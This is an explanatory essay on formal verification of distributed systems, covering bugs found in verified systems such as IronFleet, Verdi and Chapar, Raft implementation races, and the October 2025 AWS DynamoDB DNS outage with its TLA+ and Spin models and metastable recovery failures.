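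The top-level specification is 85 lines for the replication library, which must produce the same outputs as one machine running the program alone, and 34 lines for the key-value store, which must behave like a single table. The two systems together have 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof (Fonseca and colleagues counted differently). Someone who wants to know what the library guarantees can read 85 lines instead of tens of thousands. The whole project took about 3.7 person-years, and both systems worked the first time the team ran them, apart from unverified components such as the client.

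### Where the 16 bugs were

A proof is only as reliable as the things it takes for granted, which specialists call the trusted computing base: the specification, the tools that check the proof and compile the code, and the libraries, operating system and hardware underneath. The trusted computing base also includes the shim layer, a small amount of unverified code through which the verified code reaches the network and the disk. The proof relies on unproved statements about the shim layer, such as that a write to disk happens either completely or not at all.

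Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation of the three systems, listed the assumptions they could find, and tried to break them. They ran the systems with a tool that reordered and duplicated packets, cut disk writes short and made operating system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. They did not look for faults in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the proof checkers. The developers confirmed all the problems but disputed whether one was a bug.

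| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the most impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work. The zero for IronFleet's shim layer is also encouraging, since IronFleet had the fewest unverified components. Its developers had proved, for example, that every message fits into a network packet, while oversized packets caused two of Verdi's bugs. But IronFleet also attempted less, since it did not recover from crashes by reading a disk. Three of Verdi's eight bugs were in the code for that kind of recovery.

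One of the bugs in the table is hard to assign to a layer. When a Verdi machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader collected the missing entries with a function that called itself once per entry. The leader ran out of stack memory and crashed. Each new leader could then crash in the same way until the whole group was down. Coq had generated the function from verified code. The function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed. Fonseca and colleagues count the bug under the shim layer.

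### A request that could run twice

Suppose a client asks a replicated counter to add one. The counter goes from 5 to 6, but the network loses the reply, so the client sends the request again. A server that does not recognise the repeat will raise the counter to 7. Replication libraries usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring any they have already processed, so that each request runs exactly once.

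IronFleet's code checked for duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The specification requires the group of machines to behave like a single machine that executes requests in sequence, but it allows the same request to appear in that sequence twice. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the duplicate check by changing seven lines of code, and the library still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a counter and used IronFleet's own tool to prove that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value.

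This is the bug that IronFleet's developers disputed. They replied that they had known about the omission, that linearizability as they understood it did not require running each request exactly once, and that the application could filter out duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still call it a bug, because programmers who use such a library generally expect each request to run exactly once.

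Woos and colleagues' definition of linearizability does rule out running a request twice, because it gives every request a unique key and requires the equivalent one-at-a-time sequence to contain the same commands. Two teams thus proved their systems linearizable under different definitions, both written in formal logic. Each definition is unambiguous to a proof checker, but a user who reads only the word "linearizable" still has to guess which one was used.

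Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake in a test program based on the photo example. The program was supposed to check that anyone who sees Alice's message also sees the photo. Instead, it checked that the message was not empty, which it had already established a few lines earlier, so the check could never fail.

### A packet that arrived twice

Chapar's most instructive shim bug concerns the network. Fonseca and colleagues built a test of the following form, with three clients on different servers:

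```
A: write status = "draft"
A: write status = "final"
B: read status, gets "final"
B: write reply = "approved"
   (a second copy of A's first update reaches C's server)
C: read reply, gets "approved"
C: read status, gets "draft"
```

C can see B's reply but not the version B was replying to, which causal consistency forbids. Before a Chapar server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. The second copy of "draft" passes this check because everything it depends on has already arrived, so the server applies "draft" again and overwrites "final".

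The proof did not rule this out because it assumes that the network never delivers a message twice. In Lesani and colleagues' formal model, messages in transit form a collection, and delivering a message removes it, so a message can arrive late, out of order or never, but not more than once. The proof is valid under that assumption, but the actual servers sent their updates over UDP, an internet protocol that allows duplicates.

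Lost packets caused a different bug. The formal model allows for losses, but a real server that lost one packet could wait forever for the missing update and hold back later updates that depended on it. The proof covered only safety, and a server that shows its clients nothing new violates no safety property. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds whenever their stated communication properties hold, and suggested remedies such as replacing UDP and adding acknowledgements.

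Verdi had a similar problem when reading from disk. A Verdi server saves its state every 1,000 events in a file called a snapshot and logs the events that follow. If a restarting server could not open the snapshot, the recovery code ran as if there were none. But opening a file can also fail because too many others are open. In that case the server ignored the snapshot and answered clients as if the operations recorded in it had never happened.

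### Programs that passed without a proof

Bugs in IronFleet's tools could let incorrect programs pass verification. Its build program stopped reading the verifier's output at a line reporting no errors, so it missed a later line saying whether the underlying prover had crashed. The prover packaged with IronFleet did crash, because it was a 64-bit program supplied with 32-bit libraries. Together, these two faults made every program pass, including one that asserted a false statement. Interrupting the verifier from the keyboard on Linux or macOS could also produce a report that the files had passed.

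The developers fixed these bugs easily. None of them was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs, and simple checks could have caught the worst of them, such as testing that the verifier rejects an incorrect program.

### Two readings

On the optimistic reading, proof removed the class of bug it addressed. Fonseca and colleagues compared their result with a year of bug reports for four well-known unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 serious bugs sampled, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since one programming mistake is enough to make an ordinary component fail, while a verified component violates the proved property only if a mistake in the specification or the tools also happens to hide the programmer's.

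This is good evidence, but it does not measure how much proof helps. The four systems are much larger, with far more features and many users to report bugs, while the three verified systems are research prototypes. Protocol bugs were also only about 2% of the sample. Storage on single machines and management tools accounted for 390 of the 555 bugs, and none of the three proofs covered management tools.

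On the pessimistic reading, the risk moved into assumptions that nobody had proved. All 16 bugs came from false or missing assumptions, and many had serious effects. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Extending the proof to the shim layer would help, but the proof would then depend on assumptions about the operating system. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, warns that even after verifying every component, engineers would find mismatches between them. It also gives other examples of specifications that differ from what people expected. In one, the specification of FSCQ, a verified file system, described a function for saving data to disk in a way that did not match some users' understanding of it.

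The two interpretations are compatible, and both favour proof. The interface code and specifications where the bugs occurred are typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. Engineers can concentrate their reading and testing on those lines, whereas a bug in an unverified system could be anywhere. But they still have to check those lines, because a proof can succeed even if nobody has.

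### Testing a specification

Fonseca and colleagues propose two ways of testing a specification. One is negative testing, in which a developer deliberately breaks the code and checks that verification now fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification does not require whatever the developer broke. Their tool automates this by altering conditions, blocking updates to data and deleting statements at random. It rediscovered the missing exactly-once requirement after an average of 18 or 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on which function the developer told it to alter.

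The other way is to prove properties of the specification itself, as they did with the counter. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write these tests. A team can also verify an application that uses the library, because the proof will fail if the library's specification guarantees too little. That still leaves the application's own specification unchecked.

Negative testing can reveal a requirement missing from the specification only if the code already meets it. IronFleet's programmers had written a duplicate check, which the tool could remove. If the code had also ignored duplicates, no alteration would have revealed the omission. The counter test does not depend on the code, but someone has to think of the right question.

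Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that combines their specification tests with tests of the shim layer and the verification tools. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so the figure does not indicate how many new ones it would find.

### Raft with a specification but no proof of the code

Most Raft implementations have a specification but no proof that the code meets it, so they can still violate safety. Lim reported that Antithesis found safety violations when it tested Raft implementations including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

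In this simple test, a client sends random commands to three machines, and each machine keeps a count of the commands it has executed and a running hash, a short number computed from all of them. Machines with the same count must have the same hash. In one run they agreed for 243 commands, and then one machine executed a different 244th command from the other two. Disrupting the network was enough to cause such failures. Antithesis suggests that a junior engineer, or Claude, could write this test quickly. However, the test finds bugs only when something injects faults, and Antithesis sells a product that does this.

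Lim's report describes three bugs in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on. The worst is a race. Suppose machine A wins the election for term 7 just after machine B has won term 8. This is normally harmless, because A labels its entries with term 7 and the other machines can recognise them as out of date. Raft's TLA+ specification treats the handling of each message as one atomic step. HashiCorp Raft mostly does the same, but to save time it handles the leader's regular "still alive" messages on a separate thread. If B's message arrives while A is preparing an entry, it changes A's term to 8 halfway through. A then sends the entry labelled with term 8, the other machines cannot tell it from a genuine entry by B, and the logs diverge. The mistake is the same as reading and writing the spinlock in separate steps.

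The other two bugs violate liveness. In one, a leader that loses its position while handing over leadership never clears the flag that marks a handover as in progress. If it becomes leader again, it refuses every request until someone restarts it. In the other, a machine that has fallen behind receives a snapshot from the leader but keeps old log entries that contradict the snapshot. It then rejects the leader's next entries, the leader sends another snapshot, and this repeats forever. The Raft paper tells implementers to discard the log in this situation, but only in English.

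Raft's TLA+ specification doesn't cover snapshots or leadership transfer, so these two bugs could not have contradicted it. A proof like Verdi's would rule out the race, because it covers the code that handles messages. But the machines in Verdi's Raft exchange only four kinds of message, none of which transfers a snapshot or leadership. An engineer who needed those features in a verified system would have to specify them first.

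## The AWS outage of October 2025: an unwritten rule about deleting records

The programmers of HashiCorp Raft could consult an incomplete specification, but there was no formal model for the software that made DynamoDB unreachable on the night of 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. From 11:48 pm Pacific time until about 2:40 am, customers could not open new connections to it in AWS's Northern Virginia region, because an automated system had deleted the records that tell computers where to find it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the deletion to a race between two copies of the same program. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, did not fully recover until the following afternoon.

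Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the race in more detail later that year at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains an automatically generated transcript of the talk.

### Plans, Enactors and a lock made of DNS records

The domain name system (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which pass requests to servers. Each load balancer has its own address and a weight that determines its share of the traffic. Capacity changes constantly, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

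One component, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, a file listing the load balancers and weights for the whole region. Another component, the Enactor, applies the plan by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in separate groups of data centres, so the system can carry on if one fails.

An Enactor builds a complete new set of records for each plan, rather than editing the ones customers are using, and then changes one top-level record to point to the new set. An operator can undo the change just by pointing that record back to the old set. But every plan leaves a full set of records behind, and the team worried that Route 53 would eventually run out of room. So after applying a plan, an Enactor deletes plans that are much older than that one and keeps the recent ones.

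Howard says that it would be safe for several Enactors to make changes at once, but hard to reason about, so the team added a lock. Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors have to work when DynamoDB is down, so their lock is a DNS record that gives the current holder and an expiry time. Every update starts by deleting this record, specifying the exact contents it should have, and then writing it again with a new expiry time. Route 53 makes either all the changes in a batch or none of them, so if another Enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and so does the rest of the update. This does the same job as the compare-and-exchange in the spinlock.

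The lock worked as intended, but it protected only one update to one endpoint, which is one of the names customers use to reach DynamoDB. A region has several endpoints, each with its own lock. To apply a plan, an Enactor had to check that the plan was new enough, update all the endpoints and then clean up. Other Enactors could act between these steps. The team could have made the locks span several endpoints, but Howard says it decided against the extra complexity.

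### How the addresses disappeared

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and then failed several times in a row to get a lock. It waited before each retry, so it fell behind. Engineers would normally expect such failures to be spread evenly among the Enactors, but a lock that works by retrying does not guarantee this, as the spinlock example showed.

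With the plan numbers that Howard made up for the talk, the race went roughly like this:

```
Enactor 1: checks that plan 110 is new enough
Enactor 1: fails to get a lock, waits, tries again, fails again
Planner:   writes plans 111 to 145
Enactor 2: applies plan 145 everywhere and starts to clean up
Enactor 1: gets the lock and makes plan 110 active
Enactor 2: deletes plan 110 because it is so old
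```

The result of Enactor 1's check was correct at the time but out of date when Enactor 1 acted on it. After the last step, DynamoDB's main name in the region pointed to records that no longer existed. Computers that looked up the name received an answer with no addresses in it, not an error message.

The engineers had considered that a slow Enactor might install an old plan. Normally this does little harm, because another Enactor soon installs a newer one. They had not considered a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it. Suppose the clean-up after plan n deletes every plan numbered below n − K. A slow Enactor with plan p is then harmless as long as p is at least n − K. The choice of K was therefore safe only if no Enactor ever fell more than K plans behind, a timing assumption that the system did not enforce.

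### Why the system could not repair itself

The Planner kept writing new plans, so the next Enactor to apply one should have restored the addresses quickly, but a rollback feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor changed the top-level record, it used the same batch of changes to point a rollback record to the previously active plan, so that an operator could return to that plan in an emergency. With the active plan gone, the rollback record would have had to point to nothing, which the code could not handle. The whole batch failed for every Enactor that tried, so no new plan took effect.

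The rollback code relied on the active plan always existing, but the clean-up code did not ensure that it did. Each piece looks reasonable by itself. Lorin Hochstein's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that were meant to make the system more reliable but contributed to the outage: the redundant Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing batches and the rollback record.

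Engineers had to restore the records by hand. It took them 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source of the problem. Hundreds of alarms had gone off, and the one that pointed directly to the cause was hard to spot among them. Many of the repair tools also worked through the Enactor, the component that had failed. The addresses were back by 2:25 am. AWS then switched the automation off in every region, because all the regions ran the same software and the race could have happened in any of them.

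### The race in Spin and TLA+

The missing rule is an invariant that takes one line of TLA+:

```
NeverDeleteActive ==
  current_plan > 0 => ~plan_deleted[current_plan]
```

Here `current_plan` is the number of the active plan, or 0 before there is one, and `plan_deleted` records which plans a clean-up has deleted. The symbol `=>` means "implies" and `~` means "not".

A week after the outage, someone on the TLA+ mailing list asked whether TLA+ could have prevented it. In the thread, *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (2025), Andrew Helwer doubted that anyone outside Amazon had enough detail to reproduce the bug. A day later, Younas (2025) reproduced it in simplified form in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, using AWS's written account and a few assumptions.

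Younas used Spin, a model checker with its own language, Promela. The formal model has one Planner and two Enactors. Each Enactor receives a plan, notes which plan is active, compares the two plans' numbers and only then applies its own plan. Because these are separate steps, the comparison can be out of date by the time the Enactor applies its plan. Spin reported a violation after storing 23,201 states. In the trace, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3. The faster Enactor resumes its cleanup and deletes plan 3 while that plan is active.

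Demirbas built on this work in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* and asked ChatGPT to translate the Promela into TLA+. The translation treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as a single atomic action, which made the race impossible. If receiving, applying and cleaning up all happen in one step, the Enactors apply the plans in the order the Planner wrote them. The active plan is then always the newest one applied, and a clean-up that deletes only older plans can never delete it. `NeverDeleteActive` therefore holds in every reachable state, and a model checker will report success.

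A successful check does not reveal the mistake, just as it does not reveal merged steps in the spinlock. Demirbas knew that there was a race to find, but an engineer checking a new design would not know whether there was one. The mistake is weak evidence about what language models could do in general, since it comes from one translation in late 2025. Demirbas also found it easy to correct, and learned more from the translated model than from reading descriptions of the race.

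The correction was to split the action into three: receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Without the lines for the other variables, the middle action amounts to this:

```
EnactorApplyStep(self) ==
  /\ pc[self] = 1
  /\ IF ~plan_deleted[processing[self]]
     THEN /\ current_plan' = processing[self]
          /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![self] = 2]
     ELSE pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![self] = 0]
```

`processing[self]` is the plan that the Enactor received earlier, and `pc` has the same role as in the spinlock. If the plan still exists, the Enactor makes it active and then cleans up. Otherwise it gives up on that plan. The other Enactor can take any number of steps between the first one receiving a plan and applying it.

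Demirbas's trace of the violation can be worked through with K = 1, so that the clean-up after plan 2 deletes nothing and the clean-up after plan 3 deletes plan 1:

| Step | Active plan | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Planner writes plans 1, 2 and 3 | none | none |
| Enactor 1 receives plan 1 | none | none |
| Enactor 2 receives plan 2 and applies it | 2 | none |
| Enactor 2 cleans up | 2 | none |
| Enactor 2 receives plan 3 and applies it | 3 | none |
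| Enactor 1 applies plan 1 | 1 | none |
| Enactor 2 cleans up | 1 | 1 |

That is 11 steps, counting each plan the Planner writes as one.

The apply step checks only that the plan still exists. It omits AWS's freshness check, but this makes no difference here. The Enactors receive plans in ascending order, so a plan is always newer than the active one when an Enactor receives it, and a single check at that moment would always succeed.

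The limits that keep a formal model small matter more. Under the deletion rule above, a clean-up cannot delete anything until an Enactor has applied plan K + 2. Suppose the real system kept 50 old plans, and an engineer copied that number into a formal model whose Planner stops after 20. The model checker would explore every state and find nothing wrong, because no clean-up could ever delete a plan. The engineer has to reduce the threshold along with the number of plans.

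Younas removed the race by making the problematic statements atomic. In the real system, this would require a lock across all the endpoints, which the team had wanted to avoid. A smaller change that would also preserve the invariant is to have the clean-up check that a plan is inactive and delete it in one atomic step. Checking and deleting in separate steps would not be enough, because a slow Enactor could activate the plan in between.

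Neither formal model includes the rollback record, so in both, the next new plan would bring the addresses back. The models therefore reproduce how the outage began but not why it lasted nearly three hours. To model the delay as well, an engineer would have to add the rollback record and a liveness property, such as "a name without addresses eventually gets some".

### The formal model Amazon built afterwards

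The DynamoDB team had specified the database's core replication protocol in TLA+ and checked new features that affected it, according to a 2022 Amazon paper that Markus Kuppe quotes in the mailing-list thread. Nobody had modelled the DNS automation, which was a separate system. The team had tests for it, but Howard points out that a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the outage. Even if one run failed, an engineer might take the failure for a temporary glitch, rerun the test and see it pass.

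After the outage, the team wanted a formal model quickly to validate a fix. The engineers put together a description of the algorithm from old design documents and comments in the code. They then worked on a TLA+ version with Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, which also helped them come up with invariants. When they checked the result, they found that the original design was correct, but small changes over the years had made the code differ from it.

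Howard concludes that a formal model written at the beginning would not necessarily have helped. Hochstein goes further and says it would not have caught the race, because the race did not exist yet. That is true of a model that engineers write once and never update. If they had updated it with every change to the code, it could have exposed the race, but they would have had to recognise that those small changes affected the algorithm.

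The engineers next gave Amazon Q the formal model and the source code that had been running on the day of the outage, and asked where the two differed. Some differences were only simplifications. For example, the model had a fixed queue of plans, while the real Planner keeps writing new ones indefinitely. Others had led to the race, and the engineers had to work out which were which. They then changed the code and had Amazon Q repeat the comparison. The engineers had a validated fix by 22 October, two days after the outage, and AWS had it running in every region by 28 October.

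Two days is much faster than the months or years that SysMoBench estimates for describing a real system formally, but this was only one component, and the engineers already knew which failure they were looking for. The invariants are also weak evidence about what Amazon Q could have done before the outage, because it is much easier to propose the right invariant once the system has violated it.

The comparison with the code also did not prove that the two texts agree. A language model read them and reported no remaining differences, without replaying any traces. Howard, whose employer sells Amazon Q, does mention a mistake it made. When the engineers asked it to find the start of the problem in megabytes of logs, it picked out a failure at 6:49:33 UTC, but the outage had begun at 6:48, so this failure was an effect and not the cause. The answer still narrowed the search enough for the engineers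 to reconstruct the sequence of events themselves.

### What Amazon's earlier models had caught

Amazon's engineers started using TLA+ in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reported that seven teams had applied it to ten large systems, and that in every one it had either found subtle bugs or made important optimisations possible. The paper appeared in a journal in 2015 as *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. The 2014 version lists results for six components. Some of the models are written in PlusCal, which is closer to ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.

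| System | Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (disk storage) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | More confidence, but a liveness bug missed |
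| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and an optimisation verified |

Excluding bugs in proposed changes, that is ten bugs from about 3,000 lines of specification. Newcombe and colleagues give the most detail about one in DynamoDB. Tim Rath, who designed its replication, had already tested the code extensively with simulated network faults and written informal proofs, which uncovered several errors. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. The DNS race takes 11 steps in Demirbas's much simpler model, so model checking could easily have found it.

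Bogdan Munteanu's first specification was for an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found it in seconds. It also showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed still allowed the same problem to occur in another way, so the team needed a stronger fix. The DynamoDB team had a similar reason for modelling its DNS automation before switching it back on.

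Engineers new to TLA+ usually asked how anyone knew that the code implemented the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues acknowledged that nobody did. That gap mattered in 2025. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe a partial remedy from 2023 called PObserve. It checks logs from running systems against specifications in P, a language for describing systems as state machines that exchange messages. PObserve can detect mismatches between the code and the specification if they show up in the logs. But it needs a specification, and the DNS automation had none.

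Marc Brooker worked on both papers, but they differ on how hard specifications are to write. The earlier one reports that engineers at every level learned TLA+ in two or three weeks. The later one reports that many engineers outside the first teams struggled with it, which is partly why AWS turned to the P language. Brooker and Desai also expected that language models would soon help developers write specifications.

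### Was the rule obvious?

It is easy to write "never delete the active plan" after reading that a system deleted its active plan. Younas acknowledges this advantage, and the order in which Younas wrote the invariants shows how much it can matter. The first invariant was more complicated and came close to describing the accident. It said that whenever the active plan is older than the newest plan ever applied, the name must still have addresses. Younas wrote the simple rule only after rereading AWS's account, which mentions that "the active plan was deleted".

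Before the outage, an engineer would also have had to reject other rules that sound just as sensible. "The active plan is always the newest" fails briefly every time the Planner writes a new plan. "An older plan never replaces a newer one" fails whenever an operator rolls back a change, and when a slow Enactor installs an old plan, which the team had decided to tolerate. For both rules, a model checker would have reported violations that the team considered harmless. To choose the right rule, an engineer has to know which odd states the design deliberately allows.

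I still think the objection is weaker than it seems, because a simpler requirement would have exposed the same race, and people could have thought of it without seeing the outage. The requirement is that once DynamoDB's name has addresses, it must always have at least one. In Younas's formal model, the addresses disappear exactly when a clean-up deletes the active plan, so checking this requirement would have found the same violation.

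With a formal model, nobody would have had to imagine an Enactor falling dozens of plans behind, either. Gergely Orosz, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, thought it seemed easy to foresee that one Enactor might get well ahead of the others, while Howard says that the old plan was much older than the team had ever imagined. A formal model without timing assumptions allows delays of any length, and the model checker tries them all, however improbable they seem. Newcombe and colleagues recommend specifications because they let engineers state what must go right without having to list everything that might go wrong.

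However, the requirement is useful only if the formal model includes the clean-up. An engineer interested in how new plans take effect could easily have left it out as housekeeping, and then no plan in the model would ever disappear. The engineer would also have had to avoid ChatGPT's mistake of merging the Enactor's steps. Above all, someone would have had to suspect that updating DNS records was a concurrency problem worth modelling. Felipe Oliveira Carvalho argued on the mailing list that checking DNS records and then changing them in a separate step had worked for so long that nobody saw a danger in it. He added that thinking through the consequences wouldn't even require TLA+.

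Even teams that write a formal model can miss bugs if they don't check the right properties. The engineers who modelled the lock-free data structure in Amazon's lock manager had 223 lines of PlusCal and a working model checker, but they missed a liveness bug because they had not checked any liveness properties.

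## Recovery after the AWS outage: components that worked and a system that did not

By 2:25 am, AWS's engineers had restored the missing DNS records, and within 15 minutes customers could connect to DynamoDB again. But EC2 still could not launch virtual machines, and did not fully recover until 1:50 pm. During those eleven hours, the programs involved mostly did what their designers intended, but together they prolonged the outage. AWS's account of this period describes no race like the one between the Enactors.

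### Leases that timed out

A system called the DropletWorkflow Manager keeps track of the physical servers that run EC2's virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server, and the lease lapses unless the manager completes a check of the server every few minutes. EC2 places new virtual machines only on servers with a current lease.

The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed from 11:48 pm and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected. When DynamoDB came back, the manager had to establish new leases with so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, and the manager entered what AWS calls congestive collapse.

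Suppose that N servers need leases at the same moment, the manager can establish c leases per second, and an attempt times out after T seconds. If the manager divides its capacity evenly, all N attempts need N/c seconds to finish. When N/c is greater than T, every attempt times out and the servers all start again, so the manager is always busy but never establishes a lease. With invented values of N = 100,000, c = 200 and T = 300, the attempts would need 500 seconds, so each one times out with 60% of its work done.

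With 50,000 servers, the same manager would finish in 250 seconds, so it could handle all 100,000 in two batches, as long as keeping an existing lease takes little work. A manager that processed attempts strictly in order would do better at first, because the first 60,000 would succeed. It would then waste time on attempts that had already timed out, unless something removed them from the queue.

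AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers began at 4:14 am to limit how much incoming work the system accepted and to restart some of the manager's machines. The restarts emptied the queues. Both measures reduce N, and by 5:28 am every server in the region had a lease.

### The backlog moves on

Launches began to succeed again, but a new virtual machine also needs a network configuration, which it gets from a system called Network Manager. Configuration changes had piled up during the night, and at 6:21 am Network Manager began to fall behind in applying them. As a result, EC2 was launching virtual machines that could not communicate. The delays lasted until 10:36 am.

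They also affected AWS's Network Load Balancers. A separate subsystem checks the health of the load-balancing machines and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail. It was putting new virtual machines into service before their network configuration had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The next check might succeed, so machines repeatedly dropped out of DNS and came back.

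These alternating results put more load on the health-check subsystem, which slowed down. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of load-balancing machines out of service, and some applications no longer had enough capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched the failover off, which brought the healthy machines back. Meanwhile, virtual machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, had been terminated because of failed health checks, and EC2 could not easily replace them at the time.

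In response, AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, add a throttle in EC2 based on queue length, and test the lease manager's recovery.

### Metastable failure and gray failure

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues called failures like the lease collapse "metastable" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In such a failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the event has ended. Before the event, the system is in what they call a vulnerable state, in which it handles its normal load but could not recover from a large enough disturbance.

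Operators often choose that state because it is efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests per second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the whole system serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. If requests then time out before their results reach the cache, the cache stays empty.

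Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied, and engineers had to reduce the load directly to end more than half. The reports were often vague, so some classifications are judgement calls.

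The lease collapse fits the definition well. DynamoDB was back at 2:25 am, but the manager made no progress until engineers intervened almost two hours later. AWS does not use the word "metastable", but Aleksey Charapko, who worked on both papers, told Payette (2025) in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* that it would be no surprise if such a failure were a partial cause.

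Gray failure is a different problem, which Peng Huang, Chuanxiong Guo and colleagues described in 2017. A component has a gray failure when it is broken for its users but the system's monitoring reports it as healthy. The virtual machines that launched without a network connection are an example, since the launches succeeded but customers could not use the machines. AWS's Support Center had a similar problem earlier that night. It was designed to bypass an account-data subsystem whenever that subsystem failed to respond, but the subsystem returned invalid responses instead, and the Support Center locked out legitimate users.

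Gray failures are hard to capture in a specification because a fault model usually treats a component as either working or failed. A component with a gray failure appears to be working to some observers and failed to others, so a recovery mechanism that starts only after a clear failure may never start.

### Recovery as a liveness property

EC2's customers needed it to recover once DynamoDB did. For the leases, TLA+ can express this as follows:

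```
AllLeased == \A s \in Servers : lease[s] = "active"
Recovers == <>[]db_up => <>[]AllLeased
```

`[]` means "always" and `<>` means "eventually", so `<>[]` means "from some point on, forever". This liveness property requires that if DynamoDB eventually stays up, every server eventually has a lease and keeps it.

A simple formal model of the lease manager could have these two actions, along with one that switches DynamoDB on and off:

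```
Expire(s) ==
  /\ ~db_up /\ lease[s] = "active"
  /\ lease' = [lease EXCEPT ![s] = "expired"]
  /\ db_up' = db_up
Renew(s) ==
  /\ db_up /\ lease[s] = "expired"
  /\ lease' = [lease EXCEPT ![s] = "active"]
  /\ db_up' = db_up
```

Once DynamoDB stays up, no more leases expire, and each renewal stays possible until it happens. Under weak fairness for `Renew`, the number of expired leases therefore falls to zero, so `Recovers` holds for any finite number of servers. The collapse cannot occur in this formal model because a renewal takes no time and does not compete with other renewals.

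Adding timeouts is not enough. Suppose the engineer splits `Renew` into one action that starts an attempt and another that finishes it, and adds a third that times out an unfinished attempt. The model checker then reports a loop in which an attempt starts and times out forever. Weak fairness does not exclude this loop, because each timeout makes finishing temporarily impossible. The loop also appears with one server and an otherwise idle manager, so it looks like a false alarm. If the engineer removes it by assuming strong fairness for finishing, `Recovers` holds again for any number of servers. Whether `Recovers` holds therefore depends on the fairness assumption and not on N, c or T.

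To detect the overload, the formal model needs a clock, a capacity limit and a count of unfinished attempts. It can still be small, since three servers, a capacity of one lease per tick and a timeout of two ticks are enough to make N/c greater than T. With two servers, the model would not show the collapse, so the engineer has to know that this ratio matters before choosing the numbers.

AWS's engineers had recognised this limitation by 2014, when Newcombe and colleagues wrote that they could use formal specification to find errors of logic, but knew of no feasible way to predict sustained slowdowns caused by feedback such as retries. They pointed out that a system in this condition does eventually make progress, even though customers find it unusable. An upper limit on response time would express what customers want, but AWS's disks, networks and operating systems could not guarantee one.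 Brooker and Desai add that metastable failures do not fit neatly under either safety or liveness. They report that AWS increasingly uses simulation to study these failures, sometimes by attaching probabilities to existing TLA+ and P models.

### Why a promise of progress needs assumptions

The fairness assumption for finishing an attempt is an assumption about timing. Some problems can't be solved without such an assumption. One is consensus, in which several machines must agree on one value, such as the next entry in Raft's log. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that consensus needs a timing assumption in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985).

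The theorem assumes that the machines follow fixed rules without randomness, that every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, and that one machine may crash. Under these conditions, no algorithm can guarantee both that the machines eventually decide on a value and that they never decide on different values. The theorem excludes algorithms that always choose the same value. The difficulty is that the other machines cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one.

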